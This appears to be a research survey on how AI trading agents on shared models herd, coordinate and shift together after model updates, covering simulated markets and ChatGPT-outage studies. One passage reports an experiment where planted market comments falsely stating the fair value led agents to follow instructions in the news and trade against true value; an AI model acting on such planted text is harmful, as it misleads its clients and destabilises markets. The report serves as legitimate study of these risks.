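Traders trade an asset that will be worth either 0 or 100. They see the current price and the earlier trades, and each receives a private hint about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. Before seeing the hint, they say what they would do if it were favorable and if it were unfavorable. Hansen and Lee call it rational to buy on a favorable hint and sell on an unfavorable one. A trader who would do the same thing after either hint is in an *information cascade*, because the trade no longer reflects the private hint. If that trade also follows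 the majority of earlier trades, it counts as herding.

The AI agents made rational choices 61% of the time in one version of the market and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. They bought or sold regardless of the hint in 9% and 0% of decisions, compared with 19% and 12% for the professionals. None of the AI agents' cascades followed the crowd. Hansen and Lee's July 2025 draft, which covered only three models, gave a range of 56% to 92% for rational choices. The later averages include a fourth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 version uses the same four models, which are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current agents would trade.

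Some of these choices are also hard to call rational. In the second version of the market, the price responds slowly to trades, so a trader can sometimes profit by following earlier buyers or sellers even against a private hint. Herding was the more profitable choice in about 37% of the AI agents' decisions, but they never herded. Their explanations showed that this was because most of the models worked out the asset's value from the hint alone and ignored what other traders had done.

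Agents can all trade in the same direction without copying each other. An agent that relies only on its hint values the asset at 70 after a good hint and at 30 after a bad one. If the price rises above 70, every agent reasoning this way wants to sell, whatever its hint. This explains why the AI agents' cascades went against the trend. The agents acted alike because they had the same incomplete method of valuing the asset.

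Changing the colours of the hints had a larger effect. The original experiment used white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, reversing the usual association, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good news even though the instructions explained the colours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded much as it had before. In a market made up entirely of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, every agent would therefore have traded the wrong way at the same time, while a measure of herding would have stayed at zero.

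Instructions can also bring imitation back. Hansen and Lee told agents in their prompts when following the crowd would be profitable, and herding rose from 0% to 47% of decisions in the second version of the market. If a provider added such guidance to a system prompt, that one change would make many agents start imitating at once.

Hansen and Lee suggest that relying on private information could make AI traders' responses more varied, but this depends on the agents having different information. In their experiment, a computer drew a separate hint for each trader, so identical agents often took opposite sides. Agents that share a model and read the same news would lose much of this variety. Hansen and Lee did not study the risk of model monoculture, so the low rates of herding they found are not evidence against that risk.

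### From one version to the next

The same experiment allows an unusually direct comparison of two versions of a model. Hansen and Lee ran a separate market for each model, with the same asset values, hints and order of traders. All the traders in one market were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all the traders in another were its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In the first version of the market, 37% of decisions were fully rational with Claude 3.5 and 71% with Claude 3.7. Most of the difference came from agents that had been willing to trade on only one of the two hints. Decisions of that kind fell from 45% to 11%, while cascades stayed at about 18%. Moving every agent to the newer model would have produced more orders, because agents that had held back would now trade. In the second version, both models were rational 100% of the time, so the same move would have changed nothing by this measure. The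 size of a shift, d, therefore depends on the agents' situation as well as on the two models.

This comparison has two limits. Claude 3.7 ran at a higher temperature and with extra reasoning switched on, so the model version was not the only difference. Each market also started from scratch, so there was no established trading pattern for the new model to disrupt.

Newer models also differ between versions. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can turn on a light for a partner, who then guesses the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The players can't agree beforehand on what the light means, so the safe choice is to give up 5 points to remove a wall and let the partner see the animal, which guarantees the pair a net 5 points.

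Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean a cat, which let it coordinate with its own copies. In a game with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the Gemini agent reasoned that "on" naturally meant a cat, while the GPT agent reasoned that it meant a dog. Two Gemini agents would therefore do well until someone replaced one of them with a different model. Replacing both with another model would work only if its copies also agreed on a code or chose to remove the wall.

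GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often. Deployers who updated from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol would get an agent that took more risks in this game, although it is better at many other tasks. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but it tended to make coordination worse for the smaller Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini. A provider could therefore alter coordination without training a new model by changing the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code.

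Telling agents that they share a model is not a reliable remedy. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. When Ballestero and colleagues gave their models the same information, both matching and differing improved by about two percentage points.

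All of these studies compare versions in separate games. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead replaced a model in an existing team. They trained three agents of different sizes to solve problems by taking turns adding to a shared text. After 20 stages of training, they replaced the smallest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, with a newer one that had 8 billion. The team's performance on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately dropped by 18%, then gradually recovered as training continued. Although the new model was much larger, the team had learned to work with the old one. Most of the drop disappeared when the researchers first trained the new model on 500 examples of the team's work, so that its behavior would fit better with the other agents.

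Xie and colleagues also identify a problem with testing updates on old records. When one agent changes, it writes different text, so the others face new situations. If developers update several agents in turn but judge each change on conversations recorded before the first one, the possible error grows with the square of the number of agents, rather than in proportion to it as when they record new conversations after each change. A team of eight small agents reached 87.9% accuracy on another mathematics test when trained with fresh conversations and limits on the size of each change, compared with 58.7% when training reused old conversations. A provider that tests a new model on stored conversations faces a similar difficulty, because its agents' partners in those conversations were responding to the old model.

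The TeamTR replacement changed one seat out of three, and the agents had a common goal. *LatBridge* (2026) also replaces one model at a time, in a pair of agents that pass information to each other, and measures task accuracy. No published experiment seems to replace the model in every seat of a repeated game, a negotiation or a team partway through and record whether the existing arrangement survives. One-seat results are a poor substitute for such an experiment. A newcomer may fail because it doesn't match its partners, a problem that could disappear if they all changed together. But unchanged partners can also maintain an arrangement while a newcomer learns it, and an update to every agent would leave no such partners.

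Researchers could fairly easily use existing games to test the effect of updating every agent. They could let 24 agents settle on a letter, then move one, six, twelve or all of them to a newer model while keeping their memories, and later restore the old model. The convention would probably survive, because each agent's memory would still show that the letter worked. Memory would not protect Gemini's use of the light in the same way, because the agents' agreement that "on" means a cat comes from the model itself. An update could change that meaning for every agent at once. If only some agents received the update, they and their partners would have no record of the old code to help them restore it.

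## Simulated markets run by agents on shared models

In most of the games described so far, an agent's choice affects only the partner it meets. In a market it can affect every agent, because trades move the price they all see. Researchers have built simulated markets to find out when this makes a shared mistake grow and when it makes it fade. Some of these markets contain language models, while others contain simple programs whose similarity the researchers vary.

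### How a price fall can feed on itself

When many people want to sell a share, its price must drop to attract enough buyers. How far a trade of a given size moves the price is its *price impact*. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1%, and some agents have a rule to sell whenever the price falls. Their selling lowers the price by another 0.5%, which triggers more selling and a further fall of 0.25%, and so on, until the total fall approaches 2%.

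More generally, suppose each round of selling moves the price by a fraction κ of the previous move. An initial shock of Δ then grows to

total move = Δ + κΔ + κ²Δ + … = Δ/(1−κ)

The fraction κ is the *feedback gain*. A gain of 0.5 doubles the shock, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.95 multiplies it by 20. If the gain is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and the fall continues until something outside the formula stops it, such as new buyers or a halt in trading.

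Kohli, who simulated agents that manage people's savings, calculates the gain by multiplying four quantities: the agents' share of the market, the proportion of them that follow a selling rule, the amount they sell for a given fall in price, and the price impact. The gain is negative if agents buy when the price falls. Each round then undoes part of the one before, and a gain of −0.5 shrinks the shock to two thirds of its original size.

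A shared update could therefore upset a market in two ways. It could cause the shock itself, by making all the agents on one model start selling, or it could change the gain. Suppose the gain is 0.5, with all agents contributing equally, and an update makes the 40% of agents on one model sell twice as much for any given fall. The gain rises to 0.7, so the next shock will more than triple instead of doubling. An update of this second kind would cause no trades until prices moved for some other reason.

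### Traders that correct prices until they all read the same falsehood

In the trading scenarios described earlier, Ross and colleagues split each model's trades into two parts. The *corrective* part depends on the gap between an asset's price and its true value. If an asset worth $120 sells for $100, buying in response to the $20 gap is corrective because it pushes the price toward the true value. The rest is *residual*, such as extra buying because the price has been rising.

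The measured correlation concerns only this residual part, and it was stronger between more capable models. The models' scores on general ability tests, together with provider, explained about half of the variation between pairs. But the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be.

Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market with one asset. Its true value was 100 at first, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and dropped to 90 after two thirds. In each market, copies of a single model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The price rose when agents ordered more purchases than sales and fell when they ordered fewer.

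With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the model's share of the traders grew. Corrective trades push the price back toward the true value, which gives the market a negative gain, and agents that agree about that value reinforce each other's corrections. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite traded most for a given gap between price and true value, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded most cautiously. When a single model made up the whole market, the average pricing error was 1.33 with Gemini, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Sonnet. Moving every trader from Haiku to Sonnet would have raised the error by about a quarter, although Sonnet is the better model by most measures.

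In the last experiment, every agent received eight market comments each round. When the comments were ordinary and pointed in different directions, the agents still priced the asset better than noise traders did, though prices became more volatile as the agents' share grew. When all eight comments stated that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high, the agents traded against the true value. In markets with no noise traders, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of markets with only noise traders. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100% for all three under ordinary comments.

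The comments also told agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly shows that the models follow instructions they find in market news. The researchers ran each setting only three times (five in the experiment without comments), and the agents could trade only one asset. Every agent in a market used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would have priced the asset better. It does show that a change in something all the agents read can switch them from steadying a market to disrupting it, even when the models stay the same.

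### Agents that manage savings

Kohli's market is larger and more detailed, but its agents are rule-based programs, not language models. Each agent manages one client's savings, divided between cash and 20 large American stocks. The simulation uses real returns from 1990 to 2022 for the part of each price that the agents don't affect. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market.

An agent's opinion of each share combines a view common to all providers' models, a view specific to its own provider, a view based on the client's circumstances and a tendency to expect recent returns to continue. The agent acts on a new opinion only when its client talks to it, which happens more often after sharp market moves. A separate risk check runs every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which makes them hold fewer shares when prices swing more widely. Three in ten have a drawdown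 rule, which halves a client's shareholdings once the client's savings fall more than 15% below their peak.

Kohli measures the danger by how far the agents' own trading pushes down the whole market over five days in the worst 1% of cases. This fall was 62 basis points when agents managed 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. It grew more slowly than the agents' share because Kohli assumes, in line with studies of real markets, that a trade four times as large moves the price only about twice as far.

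Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that makes the same assessments but reviews each client only once a month, on different days for different clients. The worst-case fall was about one and a half to two times as large with the agents. That ratio is rough because each setting had only three runs, but a larger fall makes sense, since the agents' daily checks put sales on the same day, while staggered monthly reviews spread them over weeks.

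### Why provider concentration didn't cause market-wide selling

By Kohli's formula, the agents' opinions are equivalent to only about two independent ones with providers' current shares of the consumer market, and 2.7 with the more even shares of the business market. But the worst-case fall did not get larger when Kohli moved from fully independent opinions to a single provider. When agents held strong opinions and traded on them more, it shrank from 205 basis points with independent opinions to 144 with one provider.

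The main reason is that when agents change their opinions, they mostly move money from one company's shares to another's, which hardly affects the market as a whole. For the whole market to fall, agents must sell shares for cash at the same time, and in this simulation the risk rules make them do that.

Chain reactions explain little of the agents' joint selling. Kohli ran a deliberately fragile version in which every agent followed a risk rule and price impact grew in proportion to trade size. As the agents' share of the market rose from 5% to 20%, the worst-case fall grew from 308 to 1,052 basis points, but the estimated gain reached only 0.06, which would enlarge a shock by about 6%. The agents sold together mostly because of a common cause, a rise in volatility that triggered all their risk rules, and much less because of herding, in which agents respond to one another's sales.

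The effect depends on the type of crisis. Kohli replayed real price histories with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the sudden crash of 2020 by 858 basis points. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early and had started buying again before the market reached its lowest point, which was 148 basis points higher than it would have been without them.

The finding about concentration also follows partly from how the program works. A provider's model shapes only an agent's opinions about shares. The risk rules are set separately, so dividing the agents among more providers couldn't have made the rules less synchronized. This is realistic for a savings app that puts a fixed risk formula around a language model, but less so for an agent that uses the model to decide when to get out of the market.

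### A fault at one provider

The closest thing to a bad update in Kohli's simulations is the five-day error described earlier, which made one provider's agents too pessimistic about returns. The error pushed the market down by 105 basis points when that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 19 when it served 10%. When Kohli gave the same error to every provider's agents, the market fell 122 basis points with providers at today's market shares and 128 with ten equal providers.

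The simulated error lasts five days, about as long as OpenAI's flattery-prone version of GPT-4o stayed in use, so the duration is realistic. Kohli chose the error's size and direction. Real updates might make agents more pessimistic about some companies and more optimistic about others, which would affect the market as a whole much less. The error also ends on schedule and leaves the risk rules unchanged, so the simulation tests an update that causes a shock but not one that changes the gain.

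The falls are also smaller than the 141 basis points that the same agents' ordinary trading produces in the worst 1% of five-day periods, even when the fault is at a provider with 80% of the agents. If the simulation is roughly right, a pessimistic update on a calm day would do only minor harm. The greater danger is an update that arrives when prices are already falling and the risk rules are selling, and Kohli did not report testing that combination.

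### Which remedies worked

Kohli tested each remedy on exactly the same simulated clients and price histories, so any difference comes from the remedy itself.

| Change | Effect on the worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% |
| Double the weight on each client's circumstances | +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% |
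| A cap on agents' total trading on heavy days | −27% to −59% |
| Spread-out trades, varied settings and a cap together | −63% |

The result for ten equal providers has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a small effect in either direction is possible. The combination in the last row was much more robust than most simulated remedies. Kohli repeated it under 14 other sets of assumptions, and the reduction was always between 59% and 70%. It didn't measurably harm clients, although estimates of its effect on them varied widely between versions. The tightest cap, used alone, restricted trading on more than half of all days, but the looser cap in the combination took effect on only 0.7% of days. When an error affected every provider, the combination also reduced the resulting fall from 122 to 64 basis points.

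The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the worst-case fall by 65%. Slower trading cut it by only 19%, because it can't change the volatility that all the agents see. When every agent had a drawdown rule, slower trading cut the worst-case fall by 34%. Varying the settings had no clear effect in that case, because clients already hold different mixes of cash and shares and so reach the 15% limit at different times.

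Kohli also examined crowding, in which many agents buy or sell the same shares at once, and concluded that both model diversity and personal advice reduce it. The evidence is stronger for personal advice. Among agents with strong opinions, giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced price distortions between shares by 15%. Having ten equal providers reduced them by 5%, with a margin of error of three percentage points, and had no clear effect among agents with weaker opinions. Diversity probably helped so little because all the providers' models have an opinion in common, which adding providers does not remove.

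### A risk multiplier that grows with adoption

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, reach a more worrying conclusion about feedback. Their model multiplies losses in a crisis by 1/(1−r), which has the same form as the feedback multiplier above. The gain, r, is

r = φρβ/λ

Here φ is the share of investors that use AI, ρ is the correlation between their AI systems' signals, β is how strongly a wrong price alters the asset's real value, and λ is the price impact. For example, a company whose shares have fallen may have to pay more to borrow, which lowers its real value. AI systems then learn from the damage their predictions helped cause.

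The multiplier accelerates as adoption rises, even if r rises only in proportion to adoption. When r doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the multiplier goes from 1.25 to 1.67, and when r doubles again to 0.8, it reaches 5. Meng and Chen add a second, separate source of acceleration, but it is doubtful. In their model λ falls as adoption rises, and since λ is in the denominator, r grows faster than adoption. They describe the fall in λ as AI making the market thinner. But they define λ as price impact, so a lower λ means a deeper market, in which a given order moves the price less, and in Kohli's formula a lower price impact reduces the gain.

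When β is zero, r is also zero, and AI systems that make the same errors add to everyday volatility but do not amplify a crisis. This agrees with Kohli's finding that similar opinions alone do not produce a market-wide sell-off. The amplification in Meng and Chen's model comes from prices that change real values, whereas most of the selling in Kohli's model comes from rules that respond to volatility.

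Meng and Chen estimate r at 0.15 to 0.35, which would make crisis losses 18% to 54% larger. They infer it from American fund managers' reported holdings, company analysts' forecasts and the differences between funds' returns. These records mostly predate agents built on language models, and they date the start of the AI period to the end of 2016. They acknowledge that their estimate of β can't distinguish prices that change real values from investors who are only learning. The figures are better read as an illustration of how large the effect could be than as a measurement of today's agents.

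They also ran a simulation with 500 institutions. The largest fall was 13.8% when a tenth of them used AI and the correlation between their systems was 0.3, and 39.8% when nine tenths used AI and the correlation was 0.7. Both adoption and correlation differed between these two cases, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed.

Capping the correlation at 0.5 helped only modestly, as the formula predicts, because the correlation started at 0.6. If r had been 0.25, the cap would have lowered it to about 0.21 and the multiplier from 1.33 to 1.26. Limiting how much institutions relied on AI instead of human judgement helped more, reducing volatility by 26%. Speed limits on trading made matters worse, because fast traders withdrew and slower ones couldn't replace them. Kohli found that slower trading helped, but those agents still made all their trades, spread over several days.

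In both studies, ordinary volatility is a poor warning sign. In Kohli's simulation, yearly market volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents managed 15% of the market. Meng and Chen's model even predicts calmer markets in normal times but heavier losses in a crisis.

### A freight market that pushes back

Falling prices make agents with risk rules sell more, but in many other markets crowding discourages further crowding, because a popular supplier runs out of capacity or raises its prices. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated such a market with real language models. For 30 days, 50 agents each had one load of freight a day to send and ranked three of 20 haulage companies to carry it. The load went to the highest-ranked company with room left, and if all three were full, nobody carried it. Companies that turned loads away raised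 their prices the next day.

In the main setting, all 50 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and between 14 and 37 of them, depending on the run, made the same company their first choice on the first day. For any given set of companies, Anthropic's and Google's models had the same favourite as OpenAI's. The agents had no history to copy from each other yet, so they agreed because they had read the same list and weighed it in much the same way.

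This consensus then faded. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%, and within 13 days its price reached the maximum the program allowed. Across the first five runs, the three most popular companies attracted 79% of first choices on the first day but only 42% by the end of the month, compared with 18% if agents had chosen at random. New companies without customer ratings got work because the established ones were full. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond more slowly, the favourite still lost most of its share, only later, because the decline was mainly caused by the limits on capacity.

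The correction raised average prices from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit and halved the agents' gains from trade. It also did not happen in every market. In a larger set of 30 runs, some markets stayed concentrated on a few favourites, with the top three companies holding over 60% of first choices at the end of the month.

Dividing the agents almost equally among the three providers' models lowered the final share of the top three companies only from 46% to 41%, which could be chance with so few runs. The mixture's result was about the same as the average of the three models on their own. When all the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the top three ended up with no more than 31% of first choices, compared with 51% when all ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. A market that moved entirely from one of these models to the other might therefore settle into quite a different pattern, even though both models begin with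 the same favourite.

Showing agents each company's remaining capacity worked much better than mixing models. It reduced the top three companies' final share to 29% and roughly doubled the agents' gains from trade. Agents that could see a company filling up chose another one, so the initial crowd never formed. Ezaki and colleagues point out that all their agents had nearly identical instructions, which makes the first-day agreement a worst case. The simulated haulage companies also followed a fixed pricing formula, whereas real ones might learn what the models tend to choose and adapt to it.

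The freight market suggests a test of how well a market can correct itself after a model update. If agents on a new version suddenly favor a different supplier, that supplier will soon fill up and the agents will have to look elsewhere, so the damage would be worst in the first few days. A supplier with almost unlimited capacity, such as a software company, would not fill up, and the agents could keep favoring it for as long as the update stayed in use.

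### When more providers help

Whether it helps to spread agents over more providers depends on what makes the agents move together, which explains most of the apparent disagreement among these studies. Ross and colleagues argue that spreading agents does not address the main cause of similar behavior, since capable models from rival companies trade alike. Ezaki and colleagues also expect little from it. Kohli finds it useless against market-wide selling but valuable against a fault at one provider. Kohli's program offers the clearest comparison because it tests three causes in the same market.

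| Cause | Effect of dividing agents among ten equal providers |
|---|---|
| False information that reaches every agent | A fall of 128 basis points instead of 122 |
| Similar risk rules | A worst-case fall 0.2% larger |
| A fault in one provider's model | A fall of 19 basis points instead of 105 |

The false comments in Ross and colleagues' market are an example of common information. Using more providers would have helped there only if some of their models had been harder to fool. The freight agents' shared favourite is similar, because models from three companies drew the same conclusion from the same list. An update reaches only one provider's agents, so using several providers can still limit the reach of a bad update, even if rival models behave similarly.

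More providers would also mean more updates. If every provider released one faulty update a year, a market with ten equal providers would have ten falls of about 19 basis points each, while today's market would have one of 105 basis points and a few much smaller ones. The total disturbance could be greater with ten providers, but no single fall would be nearly as large. Ten providers would be better if the market absorbs small shocks easily and large ones badly, as the tipping points in the stag hunt suggest for conventions.

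Mixing models can also make a market harder to predict. *Machine Spirits*, a 2026 study of asset markets, found that markets with only one language model behaved nearly the same way in every run. Some models always produced a price bubble, and others never did. When six agents each ran on a different model, some runs stayed calm, others had bubbles throughout, and in 12% of runs the bubbles began only in the second half. A market on a single model may thus be stable until the model changes. If the provider replaced a model that never forms bubbles with one that always does, no one could predict the bubbles from the market's past record.

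Agents on one model may also contribute unequally to a crash. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) traced extreme price swings in a simulated market of ten agents back to individual trades, and found that a few agents caused most of the risk. In one example, the agent that contributed the most risk had instructions to follow a short-term strategy. The paper also concludes that agents tend to raise and lower risk together, but the evidence from the financial market is weak. The agents there scored between 0.25 and 0.35 on a 0-to-1 measure of this tendency, and ten agents acting independently would score about 0.25.

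An agent whose base model determines when it sells is the hardest case to classify, because its risk rule comes from its provider. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a simulation in which 400 agents on a model that sells when prices fall deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hard loss limits outside the model prevented the extra fall. An update that made a model sell this way would be a fault at one provider, but it would work by raising the gain, as in the example where 40% of agents begin to sell twice as much. Using more providers should then help against market-wide selling too, unlike in Kohli's result, where the rules are independent of the provider.

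Real trading data can't yet settle the question. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by agents, and none that recorded coordination between firms in a live market. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes simulated markets, some with 20 copies of one model and others split evenly between two models. These resemble the stages before, during and after a move to a new model, but each is a separate market. In Kohli's program, a researcher could tie the risk rules to providers and change one provider's rules partway through a run, first in a run on a calm day and then in one during a crash. Comparing the two price falls would show how much the danger of an update depends on its timing.

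## What happens in markets when a widely used model goes down

Nobody can feed false comments to every trader on a real stock exchange, as Ross and colleagues could in a simulated market. But AI services sometimes fail, and each failure takes a model away from all its users at once. Economists treat such outages as *natural experiments*, events that resemble a researcher's intervention but that no researcher arranged. Outages are useful for this because they come without warning and mostly for technical reasons. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 also removed a model from everyone, but the government order behind it was news that could have moved prices directly.

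### Stock trading without ChatGPT

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, studied 21 full outages of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US trading hours. The overlaps lasted from 16 minutes to six and a half hours and averaged about 100 minutes. OpenAI reported the causes of 11 outages, including software bugs, unstable databases and power failures at a data center. None of these causes had a plausible connection with share prices.

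The study covers retail investors, who trade their own money. Exchange records don't name traders, so Xiaoxue He identified retail trades by looking for ones that brokers carried out away from the main exchanges, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the public quote. The data cover 2,340 US stocks in five-minute windows. The study compares each window during an outage with the same stock at the same time of day on the five preceding trading days.

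| Measure | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | −5.6% |
| Price impact of a trade | −15% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved together less during outages. *Principal component analysis* finds the pattern that accounts for the most variation in a set of prices, which for stocks is usually a general rise or fall. Across the market, this pattern accounted for 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns at normal times and 11.4% during outages.

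From these results, He infers that access to ChatGPT synchronizes traders. Investors who get similar answers from one model make similar mistakes, which push many prices in the same direction instead of cancelling out. He calls the effect "GenAI-induced herding", though the traders are responding to a common source, not imitating each other.

Retail investors normally trade slightly against overnight price moves, buying after a fall and selling after a rise. This tendency was almost six times as strong during ChatGPT outages, although it started from a very low level, and responses to the previous days' returns didn't change significantly. Trading this way counteracts price moves. If ChatGPT leads investors to do less of it, the market could become less stable even when ChatGPT's advice is no worse than their own judgement.

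### How far the evidence supports synchronized trading

The evidence is stronger for prices than for trades. If ChatGPT synchronizes retail investors, their balance of buying and selling should follow a common pattern less closely during outages. Within industries, the share of variation explained by the main common pattern fell from 2.5% to 1.5%. Across the whole market, it fell only from 3.2% to 3.0%, which could easily be chance. Retail orders for a typical stock were also about as one-sided during outages as at other times.

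The drop in market-level volatility is surprisingly large for a 5.6% drop in retail volume. Professional investors who also use ChatGPT could account for some of it. But all stocks share the same market return, so including thousands of them adds little information about market-level volatility. The estimate therefore depends on how calm the market was on 21 occasions. For example, the comparison days for the outage of March 20, 2023 come from the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when markets were unusually turbulent, so a calmer day on March 20 would look like an effect of the outage. In one check, He dropped four outages that coincided with scheduled economic news but kept this one.

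A placebo test also leaves some doubt. When Xiaoxue He dated each outage a day early, the estimated drop in retail volume was still 43% as large as in the real outages, and the drop in the number of trades was 58% as large. Neither drop was statistically significant, but they suggest that trading may already have been a little slow before the outages. The test was more reassuring about industry-level volatility, where the estimated effect was only about a quarter as large as in the real outages.

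He also reports that investors disagreed more about individual stocks during outages, using unusual trading volume as a sign of disagreement. Two of his three measures subtract the whole market's turnover from the stock's own retail turnover, so they would rise whenever trading slowed across the market, even if nobody disagreed more. The third measure doesn't have this flaw and also rose, so the finding may well be right, but it has less support than three agreeing measures would suggest.

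Xiaoxue He acknowledges not having seen what investors asked ChatGPT, what it answered or which accounts traded. The results also cover only ChatGPT and only stocks that retail investors trade actively. Xiaoxue He tried to repeat the analysis for Gemini and Claude but couldn't find complete records of their outages. If some investors switched to other chatbots during ChatGPT outages, the study would understate the effect of AI as a whole.

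### Better information or shared mistakes

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) also studied outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, but reached a much more favorable conclusion. Trading volume, short-run price impact and the variance of returns all fell during ChatGPT outages, much as in the later study. Cheng, Lin and Zhao attribute these declines to a lack of informed trading. Investors who understand a company's news move its price by trading on it, so prices move less when fewer investors can digest the news.

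Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from the researchers' university, describes their study of eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. The researchers found that total trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among institutions than among retail investors. It began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place trades.

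Cheng and colleagues used the size of the drop in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much of the trading in its shares relied on AI. Companies with more AI-assisted trading had share prices that reflected information better in the long run.

Calm during an outage doesn't show which explanation is right, because removing either good information or shared mistakes would calm the market. Later prices are more revealing, since a price move should reverse if it was an overreaction but last if it reflected real information. He found that heavy retail selling normally preceded further price falls over the next 15 minutes, but that prices recovered within three to five days. This reversal was weaker for selling during outages, as the overreaction explanation predicts. However, most of the differences between outages and normal times were only marginally significant, and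 retail buying showed no reversal.

Both explanations could be partly right. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* sets out a model in which AI makes each order more informative but also makes traders' errors more correlated. In the model, markets become more efficient as adoption spreads, then less efficient once the shared errors outweigh the better information. In the paper's data, prices absorbed news more slowly during ChatGPT outages, and the gains for the companies most exposed to ChatGPT peaked in October 2023, about ten and a half months after its launch.

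Timing can explain only part of the disagreement, because 14 of the 21 outages in He's study came before that peak, as did all eight in Cheng and colleagues'. Both studies found that markets were calmer, but their samples probably share most of their 2023 outages, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate sets of events would give.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, a longer interruption, made the shares in investors' portfolios more correlated and the portfolios more volatile, according to a study by Even-Tov, Lourie and Nekrasov. ChatGPT had apparently been helping people to diversify. This is compatible with synchronization: if ChatGPT steers a million people toward the same well-diversified portfolio, each of them is safer from the failure of one company, but all of them will want to sell the same shares at the same time.

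### Outages at several providers

An investor who can't reach one chatbot may open another. If investors switch easily, an outage at one provider should have much less effect on markets than an outage at several. Lu, Xu and Vulicevic's *Do LLMs Make Markets More Efficient?* (2026) has a design that could test this. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, the paper collects outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separates severe outages at one provider from outages at several. It focuses on outages that coincided with company news and continued past the close of the New York Stock Exchange, then compares each stock's daily return with that of similar stocks.

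eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that on September 3, 2026, Claude and Grok began to fail shortly after 9:25 a.m. in New York, minutes before the stock market opened, and ChatGPT followed at 10:43. The three outages overlapped for more than an hour, and all three services were working again by 1:07 p.m. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) lists Gemini among the affected services too. Claude's API and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex also failed, so an agent set to switch to a second provider when the first failed could have lost access to both.

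Automatic fallbacks work better when only one provider fails, but they can change the behavior of many agents at once. If thousands of agents switch from the same model to the same substitute within minutes, the effect resembles a shared update. They keep running, but unless their deployers have tested the substitute in the same job, nobody will know in advance how differently the agents will act.

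Researchers will have many outages to study. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises a count of days on which users reported at least ten times the usual number of problems with a service. Four major AI apps had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. But as outages become routine, more users will prepare for them, and the effects of losing one model will become harder to detect.

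### Trading bots that keep running

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a much larger record, with 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu counted 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours that affected developers using the models of 17 companies. At least one of these companies was having such a disruption about one-seventh of the time. Of the disruptions with a stated cause, 20% came from changes to the company's software or settings, so some outages result from faulty updates. That percentage is rough because 95% of status reports gave no root cause.

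Wu matched these disruptions with trading on Ethereum, a blockchain whose public ledger records the release of new programs and the trades that programs make. The traders run bots that exploit small price differences between exchanges, or that buy just before someone else's order and sell just after it. An operator usually deploys a new bot by placing a program called a contract on the blockchain. The ledger can therefore show whether an outage stops operators from deploying new bots, stops their existing bots from trading, or both.

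| Ethereum activity, compared with normal | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses releasing a new trading contract, day of an eight-hour disruption | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| The same, one day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| The same, two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| The same, three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |
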